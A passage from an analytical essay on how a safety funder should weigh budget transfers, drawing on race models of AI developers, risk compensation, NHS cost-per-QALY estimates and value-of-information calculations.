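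The offset also takes time, because developers need months or years to build on a safety improvement, and risk is lower in the meantime. They respond less if the improvement mostly protects systems of medium capability, because stopping at that level becomes more attractive. If k is zero, a laboratory that believes its safety knowledge is twice as good as it is will choose twice the capability, which lowers the chance of survival from 37% to 14%. Further safety work would still leave that chance unchanged, as it would without the mistake.

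Several later studies of driving and other activities found little or no risk compensation. The essay argues in response that drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer, but it still predicts a partial offset in most cases.

### When developers compete

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* opens with a puzzling hypothetical in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems (make them act on people's values) and tell every relevant company and government. Years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

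In the model behind the app, by Robert Trager and four co-authors, this happens because companies compete. Each company chooses how much performance to seek. More performance helps it beat its rivals but makes a disaster more likely. The breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, so companies can seek more performance for the same risk. According to Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, this can cancel the whole safety benefit.

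Companies cannot respond this way if they are already near the *performance boundary*, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety research is then most useful when companies care least about safety, because they have already pushed performance to its limit. If they are more cautious, a small safety improvement may not reduce risk at all, while a large one first moves them to the boundary and then reduces risk. Total risk can also rise, but only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the contest has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination very unlikely in practice.

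In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that risk rises more readily in a race between two states. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It chooses whether to use the technology now or wait, and whether to use the most capable version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. Using the most capable version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. At level 3 the technology is safe. The states' *enmity* is the harm from losing the race divided by the harm from a disaster.

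In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. Each time a state at level 2 uses the weaker version, there is a 5% chance of disaster. The table shows what happens as the most capable version becomes safer. Its last column is calculated from their assumptions, for the safest equilibrium in each case.

| Risk each time a state uses its most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
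|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if they draw level, they use the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version; if they draw level, both use the most capable | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both always use the most capable version | 17% |
| 5% | Both always use the most capable version | 5.3% |

Cutting the risk of the most capable version from 25% to 16% makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Cutting it further, from 16% to 5%, lowers that likelihood, because the states are already taking the greatest risk they can. Even then, a disaster is more likely than when the risk was 25%, unless the weaker version becomes safer too.

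When enmity between states is higher, they use the most capable version even when it is more dangerous. Safety improvements are then more likely to reduce the overall risk, although the race itself is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they are good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

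They also find that a state that is behind can be more reckless than one that is level, if it hates to lose and has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a laboratory game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A rival's unsafe choice in one round also strongly predicted that a player would choose unsafely in the next. Players chose the unsafe option less often when the risk to themselves was highest, as risk compensation would predict, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

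Competition does not always make developers hurry. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model a race in which luck also affects who wins. When luck matters enough, a small gain in performance hardly improves a developer's chances of winning, so skimping on safety is not worth the danger. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may even delay deployment to learn from its rival's experience. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

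### Race models from 2026

Economists published several models of AI races in 2026. These models show what firms would do under stated assumptions, but none measures how real companies have responded to safety research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to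 win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at that critical number of competitors. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk. But if a foundation's grant to a safety team inside an AI company replaces the company's own safety spending, the grant could end up funding faster development.

Choosing a cautious company does not fully solve the problem. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety when their competitors are almost as safety-conscious. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* adds that cautious laboratories may act on new safety findings and turn down profitable work, while reckless ones ignore the findings and gain a competitive advantage.

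*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any moment, between zero and one. A safety threshold, the highest capability that is currently safe, rises at a fixed speed g below one. If either firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

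The result is simplest when the hazard does not depend on how far a firm is above the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing at full speed is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its plan alone), but staying level with the threshold forever is not. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the reverse is true. Between these values either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

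With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, firms therefore race when safety is slow, but restraint is possible when it is fast. This is a rare case in which the induced effect helps, because faster safety progress reduces the growth firms give up by staying level with it and so encourages restraint.

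But safety work that makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose g is 0.5 and researchers cut the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4. Before the cut, two firms that start at the threshold can stay there without risk. Afterwards, staying there permanently is no longer an equilibrium, and if the firms race for ever, they will eventually cause a disaster.

Fast safety progress may also fail to end a race. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress makes racing safer by keeping racing firms closer to the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the firms' top speed. With the growth rates above and the paper's illustrative discount rate of 3, this happens whenever the hazard rises by no more than 4 per unit of distance.

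Gan estimates how much of a safety improvement a race would undo. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each laboratory's speed affects only its own third of the total hazard, so each laboratory has less reason to slow down than a regulator who could slow all three.

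Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories spend 50% on capability research, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. He then changes how productive safety research is.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to baseline | Risk if capability research stays at 50% | Share that the laboratories choose | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
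| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% |

Making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the risk by 12 points if the laboratories did not respond. But they speed up, because a delay would now remove less danger, and this cancels about 3 points of the reduction. Across the higher levels of productivity, their response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction, so safety research still lowers the risk.

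When safety research starts out less productive, the laboratories' response to an improvement reduces the risk further. At three-quarters of baseline productivity, they learn so little from a delay that they race as fast as they can. Raising productivity to the baseline would cut the risk from 89% to about 81% if they kept racing at that speed. But they slow down because they now learn more from each month of delay, and the risk falls to 75%.

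Requiring more safety research does less to reduce the risk than limiting speed. If every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the laboratories raise capability research to 75% and the risk is 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, the risk is 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

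If a single laboratory adopts the share that would be best as a common rule, its two rivals reduce their own shares only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Limiting all three laboratories to that share would reduce the risk to 6%. These percentages come from the same illustrative assumptions as Gan's model of a single laboratory, so the direction of each response is more informative than its size.

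### Safety research that advances capability

Safety research can also make systems more capable, whether or not anyone's attitude to risk changes. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes this effect from risk compensation using the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. The method makes a given system more reliable, so a laboratory may feel comfortable releasing a stronger one, which is risk compensation. The method may also have helped laboratories to build stronger systems, which is a *capability spillover*.

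Spillovers matter most for developers at the performance boundary, who have no room to offset better safety unless a spillover moves the boundary. Modeling Cooperation leaves this possibility out of its main results. It expects that such a developer would offset some of the improvement, though probably less than a developer far from the boundary would.

The constructed example shows how much spillover would cancel the benefit. Suppose a technical limit holds capability at 0.5 and research doubles safety knowledge from 1 to 2. If the limit stays at 0.5, the risk falls from 12.5% to 6.25%. If the same research raises the limit to 0.6, the risk is 9%, because the developer uses all the capability available. If it raises the limit to about 0.71, 41% above the original, the risk is back to 12.5%. For small changes, the research reduces risk as long as it raises capability by less than half the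 percentage by which it improves safety knowledge.

A legal cap on capability prevents both kinds of offset, risk compensation and spillover, provided it is enforceable and does not rise when the technology improves. A purely technical limit prevents only risk compensation.

### Which transfers change sign

A board can include these responses by estimating the fraction of the direct gain that they take back. If that fraction is f, and the effects are small, a transfer raises S when

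(1 − f) × direct gain > loss from the paying programme

Suppose moving money to safety research directly raises S by 1 point, while the cut to the other programme lowers it by 0.6 points. The transfer is worthwhile as long as developers' response offsets less than 40% of the gain. In Gan's model the offset is 26% to 34%, so S still rises slightly. If the cut lowers S by 0.8 points instead, the same offset makes the transfer harmful. A partial offset therefore changes the sign only when the direct gain and the loss are fairly close.

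When f is above 1, moving money into the research lowers S even if the programme giving up the money loses nothing. Moving money out of the research would raise S even if the programme receiving it achieved nothing. An f above 1 is most likely when developers are holding back out of fear, the research makes their most capable systems safer, and no rule or technical limit stops them from going further. If developers are already at a firm limit, risk compensation alone cannot raise f above 1.

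Transfers between safety research and enforcement are especially easy to misjudge. In the constructed example, suppose the board funds research that raises z to 2 and inspectors who enforce the capability cap of 0.5, so the risk is 6.25%. The board then moves the inspectors' money into research, which raises z to 3. If the board assumes that capability will stay at 0.5, it expects the risk to fall to about 4.2%. But without inspectors, the developer chooses a capability of 1.5, and the risk rises to 37.5%.

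Moving money from research to inspectors can reduce the risk even if the research suffers. If z is 2 and there is no cap, the risk is 25%. If the transfer lets inspectors enforce a cap at 0.5 but sets the research back to z = 1, the risk falls to 12.5%. *Notes on risk compensation* also recommends testing systems to show developers that a risk is larger than they believed, because they are then likely to hold back.

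### Withholding the work

A larger budget still cannot lower the best attainable survival probability if every old allocation remains available and works as well as before. Suppose a funder with a small budget leaves z at 1, and the risk is 12.5%. A larger budget would let it raise z to 2, which would double the risk if no cap exists. If the developer reacts only to the research itself, the funder can keep the risk at 12.5% by leaving the extra money unspent, because the developer then keeps capability at 0.5.

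The funder can withhold the work only until the findings reach developers. It gives up this option at the start if its grant lets researchers publish whatever they find. Withholding the work may also fail if another funder pays for the same research.

If developers react to the budget, as the health ministry did, the result can fail. Suppose the developer hears about the larger budget, expects z to reach 2, and commits to a capability of 1 before the research is finished. The risk is then 25% if the funder releases the research, and 50% if the funder withholds it, because z stays at 1. Releasing it is the better choice, but the best attainable survival probability has fallen from 87.5% to 75%.

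## Where the numbers come from

The figures for the foundation's programmes are all invented, and a real board would have to estimate them. Health and safety spending is a good example of how to do this, because ordinary deaths are common enough to count. Economists have tried to measure what people lose when money moves within this spending, and their critics have shown how such measurements go wrong.

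### Saving more lives with the same money

Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who worked together at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, calculated in 1996 how many more lives the United States could save by spending the same money on different safety measures. They used their team's collection of published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls. The median measure costs $42,000 per year of life saved, according to *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), but some save more money than they cost and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

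National figures for cost and effect existed for 185 of the measures. Tengs and Graham asked two experts on each measure what share of its target population received it. They then imagined reallocating the same total spending, starting with the measures that cost least per year of life saved.

Tengs described the results in 1997 for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The best allocation of the same money would save about 1.23 million, or roughly 60,000 more lives each year. The average cost of a year of life would fall from about $36,000 to $17,000, but the last measure funded would cost about $600,000 per year of life, because the cheaper ones would already be fully funded.

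Tengs gives an example of a single transfer. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell disease costs $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to screening would reach the 20% of black newborns who were not being screened and save 192 years of life. At $5.4 million per year of life, the plants' workers and neighbours would lose about three days of life in total.

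Nobody could make that transfer, because the companies that own the plants pay for the controls. If the government relaxed the rule, the companies would keep the $45,000 and hospitals would get none of it. Tengs counts costs to society, whoever pays them, so no single board could have reallocated the $21.4 billion.

Some of the money that Tengs and Graham reallocated may never have been spent. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental rules, and that the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of them into effect. Tengs told the US Senate that the calculation treated just 20 of the 185 as completely unused, so it must have counted spending on at least 59 rules that the agency never put into effect. Tengs answered that, according to the experts, some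 companies might have adopted such measures anyway. Heinzerling finds this implausible, since a company would be paying large sums for benefits that mostly go to other people.

Heinzerling also objects that the calculation counts only lives, so it leaves out the benefits of a rule that prevents illness or protects a river. Graham had described the 60,000 deaths as "statistical murder", and opponents of regulation took up the figure. But more than half of the possible gain came from medicine, and less than 2% came from moving money among the environmental agency's own rules. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, Heinzerling (2003) says her main aim was to dispel the myth that regulation was to blame for the deaths. Her criticisms cast serious doubt on the total of 60,000, but not on the finding that some measures save lives thousands of times more cheaply than others.

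### What the health service gives up

The National Health Service (NHS) in England comes closer to a fixed budget. When the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends a new treatment, the NHS has to pay for it by cutting something else. NICE measures health in *quality-adjusted life-years*, or QALYs, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in full health. For about two decades, NICE generally approved treatments costing up to £20,000–£30,000 per QALY. This threshold makes patients healthier overall only if the NHS cuts services that cost at least as much per QALY.

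Nobody records which services a hospital cuts to pay for a particular drug. In *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) therefore compared the 152 local bodies that then held most of the NHS budget. They estimated how these bodies divided extra money among 23 areas of medicine, and how spending affected deaths in the 11 areas where they could measure this. Places with sicker people often receive more money, which can make spending look useless or harmful. To correct for this, they relied on differences in spending that came from factors that should not otherwise affect deaths.

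They then converted deaths into QALYs. This step assumes that extra spending reduces the other harm a disease does by the same fraction as it reduces the years of life lost to that disease. Their central estimate is that in 2008 the NHS gained one QALY for every extra £12,936 it spent and lost one for every £12,936 it cut.

One of their examples is ranibizumab, a drug for an eye disease caused by diabetes. At its original price, it would have cost the NHS up to £80 million a year. If the NHS had spent that much on the drug, other patients would have lost about 6,184 QALYs, partly through 411 additional deaths, mostly from circulatory, respiratory and digestive diseases and cancer. About 4,987 of those QALYs, or four-fifths, come from lower quality of life during illness, so most of the estimate depends on the assumption about equal fractions.

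The main criticisms came from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), which receives money from the pharmaceutical industry and employed one of the study's authors. According to OHE (2015), the researchers had no data on QALYs and good data on deaths in only four areas of medicine. They also compared different places at one time, instead of following each place as its budget changed. An earlier version of the study, with a slightly different assumption, had produced an estimate of £18,317.

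These critics think that £12,936 is probably too low. Claxton and his co-authors think it is more likely too high, partly because they counted the effects of spending over only one year and so missed most of the benefit of preventing disease. They estimate an 89% chance that the true figure is below £20,000 and a 97% chance that it is below £30,000, but these percentages leave out some of the doubt about whether the method is right.

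### The dispute over NICE's threshold

In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the threshold to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States. The change took effect on 31 March 2026. In return, British pharmaceutical exports to the United States, worth at least £5 billion a year, will face no tariffs for at least three years, according to the government's press release *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year than the roughly 70 it approves now.

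An editorial by eight health economists, Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, cites an estimate from Claxton and a colleague of the harm to other patients. If new medicines cost the NHS another £1 billion a year, the services it cuts to pay for them could mean about 4,500 more deaths and nearly 120,000 lost QALYs every year. That works out at roughly £8,300 per QALY, well below the 2015 estimate. The health department uses a third figure, £15,000, which it reached by adjusting the 2015 estimate for inflation and uncertainty, as ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* explains. (ABPI is the drug companies' trade association.)

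| Cost per QALY | Where the figure comes from | QALYs per £1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| £8,300 | Implied by the 2025 estimate of harm | 120,000 lost |
| £12,936 | 2015 study | 77,000 lost |
| £15,000 | Health department | 67,000 lost |
| £18,317 | Earlier version of the 2015 study | 55,000 lost |
| £25,000 | Lower end of the new threshold | 40,000 gained |
| £35,000 | Upper end of the new threshold | 29,000 gained |

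The estimates of the loss differ by a factor of more than two, but all of them exceed the gain from medicines priced at the new threshold. However, they use prices from different years, and adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap between loss and gain. It could close the gap for the highest estimate at the lower end of the threshold.

The industry also cites inflation as a reason for the increase, since NICE had not changed its threshold in more than twenty years. Vallejo-Torres and her co-authors reply that the threshold is not a price and should reflect how much health the NHS would get from the money elsewhere, which depends on which services the NHS is cutting and how well they work. Claxton and his co-authors found that NHS spending rose by 6% between 2007 and 2008 while the cost of a QALY fell by 5%. They warn against reading much into a single year's change, but it suggests that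 the cost of a QALY need not follow prices.

The case for the deal also includes benefits outside the health service. ABPI's *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* accepts that the opportunity cost is real but complains that critics overlook the wider economy, and the government expects more investment and secure jobs. Vallejo-Torres and her co-authors consider these benefits highly uncertain. Estimates of lost QALYs cannot settle this part of the argument, because they measure health rather than economic benefits.

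If new Treasury money covers the full cost of the UK–US trade deal to the NHS, the NHS need not cut anything. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the deal would still make it harder for the NHS to get the most health from its resources (*NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*). The new money would have an opportunity cost even without cuts, because it could have bought more health in ordinary care.

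That cost depends on the alternative. *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* (Edwards, 2026) cites research suggesting that £3 billion spent on preventing disease could produce 618,000 QALYs, at about £4,900 each. That is about three times as many as the same money would produce through treatment. Prevention may be the best alternative use of the money, but a hospital that has to find savings will not necessarily cut prevention. A board likewise has to estimate separately what the programme losing money would cut and what the best alternative would achieve.

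People who gain from such a decision are much easier to identify than those who lose. The government could name two cancer drugs that NICE had already approved under the new threshold. Marshall (2026) reports the industry's count of patients who might gain in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. No one can list the patients whose care became worse, so their losses appear only in statistical estimates.

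### The cost of moving scientists

Research money produces results only if scientists do the research, and they do not change subjects easily. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The NIH sometimes offers grants for research on a topic it has chosen, and Myers examined which scientists applied and how much the topic differed from their earlier work. He found that it takes a large amount of expected funding to persuade a scientist to move to even a slightly different topic. But the grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra expense.

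When switching costs are high, part of the foundation's transfer pays people to move instead of paying for their work. In the first example, the disputed million added 0.05 points at detection and 0.20 at launch safety. If each dollar of that million is equally useful, switching costs would have to absorb three-quarters of it before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. If the two gains were closer, switching costs could easily reverse the result.

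A board that tries moving money between programmes and then changes its mind can return the money at once, but the original programme may be left with less capacity than before. Suppose an epidemiologist spends two years learning about missile warning systems, and the board then decides that detection needed her after all. She has to catch up on two years of work in her old field, which the board may have to pay for, and her former team may have broken up.

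US biodefence research is a larger example. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government greatly increased spending on research into microbes that could be used as weapons. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the NIH, Elias Zerhouni. They complained that the emphasis on biodefence was drawing resources away from basic research and from microbes that mattered more for public health, and pointed to a fall in the number of grants for such work. Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who led the institute responsible for most of the biodefence research, replied that the biodefence budget was additional money that would not otherwise have gone to the research the signatories wanted to protect.

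Both claims could be partly true. If Congress would not have provided the money for anything else, the increase did not take money from other work. But the number of trained microbiologists and suitable laboratories could not grow as quickly as the budget, so new grants could still draw people away from older subjects, and that loss of capacity would not appear in any budget.

The number of grants alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. If the NIH had moved money out of ordinary microbiology, we would expect a smaller share of good applications in that field to have succeeded. If scientists had left to work on biodefence, we would expect fewer applications, with about the same share succeeding. A foundation that starts a large new programme could record the number of applications and the share that succeed in its older programmes at very little cost.

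### When nobody can observe the outcome

Claxton and his co-authors could compare 152 places because people die in all of them every year. A safety foundation has only one world to observe, and if its work succeeds, there is no catastrophe to record. NunoSempere rules out randomised trials because nobody can rerun history with different grants. Ordinary track records also provide little evidence. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time with no safety work, and about 95% of the time if safety work halved the risk.

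Funders can instead break the effect of a grant into steps and estimate each one. NunoSempere's estimate for technical AI safety research, which runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point (hundredth of a percentage point) of risk removed, comes from four inputs:

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the whole field | 0.01% | 2% | 200 |
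| People in the field | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Yearly cost per person | $70,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Years worked so far | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |

Multiplying the last three inputs gives the field's total cost, and dividing this by the risk it has removed gives a cost per basis point. A funder could narrow down those three inputs by checking payrolls. The amount of risk removed is by far the most uncertain of the four, and there is nothing to check it against. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspects that the field has removed more risk than this range allows. NunoSempere mentions that the field may have done harm by drawing attention to AI, but the calculation assumes that it hasn't.

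Breaking the problem into steps shows people where they disagree, but it can also hide a judgement about the answer inside an input that looks like a measurement. The result is an average for the whole field, so a board still has to decide whether the next grant would do better or worse than that.

Intermediate outcomes are easier to observe. A funder can count research papers, new laws or trained people, and can sometimes find a natural comparison. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants who were just above and just below the bar for a fellowship. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in their later careers is probably due to the fellowship. But to choose between a programme that produces ten researchers and one that produces a law, the board still needs to know how much the researchers and the law would each reduce risk.

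Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. NunoSempere thinks this can work if the experts are good, but notes that one well-known fund spends only about an hour on each grant. A funder that copies another's decision may therefore be relying on about an hour of thought.

Experts also disagree widely. In February 2026, before a meeting of leading people in AI safety and existential risk, 59 participants estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100. The median was 25% and the average 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Some said they did not count every loss of human control as a disaster, so the participants were not all estimating the same thing. People who think the risk is small are less likely to make a career of reducing it, or to be invited to such a meeting.

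Respondents to the same survey said whether each of several problems should receive more or less effort. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while opinion leaned slightly towards less work on preventing AI systems from seizing power themselves. Respondents judged each problem separately, with no fixed total, so they could ask for more work on nearly everything, which does not help a board decide where to take the money from. A better survey for that purpose would have each person divide 100 points among the problems, or choose which of two programmes should lose its last million.

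In memos written for the meeting, participants broadly agreed that AI safety lacks talent more than money. If they are right, a board needs to know how many good people a grant would bring into a programme and how much each would reduce the risk. Recruiters can estimate the number of people fairly well.

Funders can also set limits that identify clearly good or clearly bad projects without a precise estimate. For the lower limit, NunoSempere imagines the existential risk community spending all its money to remove all the risk, which works out to about $5.4 million per basis point. A project that costs less than this is worth funding. For the upper limit, NunoSempere imagines an emergency project that employs 10 to 100 million people for decades and prevents an otherwise certain catastrophe. This works out to about $3 billion per basis point, and a project that costs more is a poor use of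 money. But the upper limit is more than 500 times the lower one, and most of a board's difficult choices fall between them, as does most of the range for AI safety research.

### Averaging survival instead of the inputs

A board that does not know which of two scenarios is true can still calculate its overall chance of survival. If the first scenario has probability q and gives a survival probability of S₁, and the second gives S₂, then

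S = q × S₁ + (1 − q) × S₂

For the same reason, a board that trusted all 59 respondents equally would use their average risk estimate of 34% rather than the median of 25%.

Averaging the inputs before doing the calculation often gives a different answer from averaging the results. Suppose the NHS is equally likely to lose a QALY for every £8,000 it cuts or for every £18,000. A cut of £1 million then loses either 125 QALYs or about 56, an average of 90. Using the average cost of £13,000 gives only 77. The board would have to use a cost of about £11,100 to get the right answer of 90. Claxton and colleagues likewise advise setting the threshold below their average estimate, because overestimating the cost does more harm than underestimating it.

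The error can also reverse a decision. Suppose the foundation is again considering moving $1 million from detection to launch safety, and that detection would lose 0.14 points of survival. (These numbers are new but also invented.) Launch safety would spend the money on specialists, but the board does not know whether they are plentiful or scarce, and considers the two equally likely. If they are plentiful, launch safety can hire ten, and because it can choose the best, each adds 0.03 points to survival. If they are scarce, it can hire only two, who are less suited to the work and add 0.01 points each.

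| | Plentiful | Scarce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists hired | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Points added by each | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total gain at launch safety | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Loss at detection | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Net effect of the transfer | +0.16 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

The transfer raises survival by 0.02 points on average. A board that multiplied the average number of specialists by their average usefulness would get a gain of 6 × 0.02, or 0.12 points, and wrongly conclude that the transfer lowers survival by 0.02 points. The actual gain is larger because specialists are most useful in the scenario in which launch safety can hire the most of them. Multiplying the averages would be correct if the number hired and their usefulness were independent.

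### The value that reverses the decision

The board chose equal chances only because it had no better idea. As with the lost capacity in the ledger, it can look for the break-even point instead, which here is a chance of plentiful specialists. Writing q for that chance,

0.16q − 0.12(1 − q) = 0

which gives q = 3/7, or about 43%. This is the *reversal value*. If one board member thinks the chance is 60% and another thinks it is 90%, they should both vote for the transfer and can stop arguing. If one says 30% and the other 60%, their disagreement matters.

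In the NHS dispute, the reversal value for a medicine is its own cost per QALY. Approving a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY improves health overall only if the services the NHS would cut cost more than that per QALY. The two estimates for those services, £8,300 and £18,317, are both lower, so approval does more harm than good under either, though the number of people harmed differs greatly.

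A board should calculate the reversal value for each uncertain input, but also check what happens if several are wrong at once. In the example, the transfer would also stop being worthwhile if detection's loss were more than 0.16 points. A loss of 0.15 points or a 45% chance of plentiful specialists would not change the decision alone, but together they would make the transfer reduce survival by about 0.004 points.

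Minimax regret, the rule Gan used for a laboratory's computing power, also favours the transfer, because the board's maximum regret is 0.12 points if it makes the transfer and 0.16 if it refuses. But the rule does not use probabilities, so it would still favour the transfer if the board learned that specialists were almost certainly scarce, and the board would then be wrong to follow it.

### Paying to find out

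The board could also advertise a few launch-safety posts before it moves the money, to see who applies. The value of this trial is the probability that it changes the decision, multiplied by the increase in the probability of survival if it does.

Without a trial, the board would make the transfer. If a trial always gave the right answer, the board would cancel the transfer in the scarce scenario, which has a 50% chance, and avoid a loss of 0.12 points. The trial would therefore be worth 0.06 points on average. If it costs $100,000 and the money comes from detection, where each million dollars adds 0.14 points, the loss from detection is 0.014 points, so the trial is well worth running.

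A real trial can give the wrong result. If it is right 80% of the time in either scenario, the result will favour keeping the money at detection half the time. In four out of five of those cases the board avoids a loss of 0.12 points, and in the fifth it misses a gain of 0.16, so it gains an average of 0.064 points across them. Because those cases arise half the time, the trial is worth 0.032 points, which is still more than it costs. At an accuracy of about 67% its value equals its cost, and at 57% or less it is worth nothing, because the board would do just as well by ignoring the result.

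Delay also reduces the value of a trial. If the trial takes three months, and any transfer the board then makes loses a quarter of its benefit for the year, the 80% trial raises survival by only 0.005 points more than acting immediately.

The board should not run a trial when it is already fairly sure whether specialists are plentiful. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that they are, even a perfect trial has only a 10% chance of changing the decision, though it might teach the board a lot about the labour market. The trial is then worth 0.012 points, which is less than its cost.

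Advertising the posts also measures only an intermediate outcome, the number of specialists who would come. The board infers how useful they would be from that number because the two are correlated in its scenarios. If they were independent, the board would learn only the number. Its best choice without a trial would then be to keep the money in detection, and a perfect count of the available specialists would be worth 0.03 points instead of 0.06.
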